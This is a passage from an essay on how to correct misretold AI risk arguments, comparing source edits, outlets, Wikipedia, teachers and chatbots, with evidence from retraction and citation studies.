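### Five places to put a correction

Without such a survey, the routes to the missing audience can only be compared indirectly.

| Route | Whom it could reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the source | Everyone who opens it from then on | People who know only a retelling may never open it |
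| The outlet that printed the error | Its regular readers, many of whom saw the error | Its editors have to agree |
| Wikipedia | People who look the argument up | Few people check what they have just read |
| Teachers | Students, often before they hear the drifted version | A teacher's own mistake reaches the whole class |
| Chatbots | Anyone who asks about the argument | People who feel sure of it have no reason to ask |

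The best evidence that marking a text works comes from retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical research, which found that retraction cut a paper's yearly citations by 65% and 69%. In an extreme case, Replication Index's *Citation Counts in Psychological Science After the Bubble Burst* (2024) reports that citations of the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, whose fraud came to light in 2011, had fallen to 27% of their peak. Retraction is a much stronger message than a rebuttal, so the notice's position can't explain the whole difference. But someone about to cite a paper is much less likely to miss a notice attached to the paper itself.

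Authors may worry that admitting an error will damage the rest of their work. Research mentioned by Coupé and Reed partly supports this. Citations of an author's earlier papers fell by about 7% a year after a retraction, but not if the author had reported the error. This is a small argument for labelling a revision as a revision instead of a clarification.

With AI risk arguments, the source is often accurate and the error is in the retelling. Editing the source can prevent new misreadings, as AI 2027 tried to do with its foreword, but the people who most need the correction have read something else, so a correction notice should appear on whatever they read.

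The most promising way to correct a recent news story is through the outlet that printed the error, because it already reaches the right audience. The fact-checking sites in 2016 mostly didn't. A note added to an old article will reach only people who open it later, so a new article or a post to the same followers would be better. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's article observed that journals may know who downloaded a paper but don't email those people when a correction appears. A newsletter's author can easily send the correction to the list that received the error.

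Wikipedia is a good place to correct older arguments, which people meet in many places and may look up years later. Few people will check it right after reading something wrong. Guess and colleagues found that only 2.0% of visits to untrustworthy sites were followed by a visit to Google within 30 seconds, compared with 4.0% for ordinary news sites. Some people may have searched later. Wikipedia's rules on sources can delay a correction, as happened with the basilisk.

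Teachers could reach people like Gates's interviewees, who hadn't yet heard any version. Field's participants had either taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, and most still knew little about instrumental convergence, so there is room for a short explanation in those courses. Teachers would need a source they trusted, and if a canonical restatement had itself drifted, the courses would spread the drifted version efficiently. Gates and colleagues have also tried a substitute for conversation that takes less effort. *AI Risk Discussions* introduces a website based on the interviews, which they hoped people would forward to technical AI researchers, though someone still has to know which researcher needs it.

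A chatbot that answers from canonical texts, like an FAQ, can correct an error only if someone asks the right question. A general-purpose chatbot might do better because people also use it for other tasks. Someone who asked for help with a talk about an AI that a factory owner orders to make paperclips could learn, without having asked, that Yudkowsky's version is different. This isn't guaranteed, because the factory version is common online, and a chatbot that has learned it could just as easily polish the talk and leave the error in.

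Correcting the person preparing that talk does more good than correcting any one member of the audience. Suppose a columnist with 20,000 readers is about to repeat the factory story, and 30% of them will believe it. An email that changes the columnist's mind before publication keeps 6,000 people from picking up the drifted version, more than four times as many as the correction at the start of this section set right. Branch's results suggest that checks before publication may help. The 2048 projection appeared in 28% of papers with a single author but in only one of the 57 papers with ten or more, perhaps because someone in a large group was likely to know about the dispute. Large groups also differ from lone authors in other ways, but asking one well-informed person to read a draft takes little effort.
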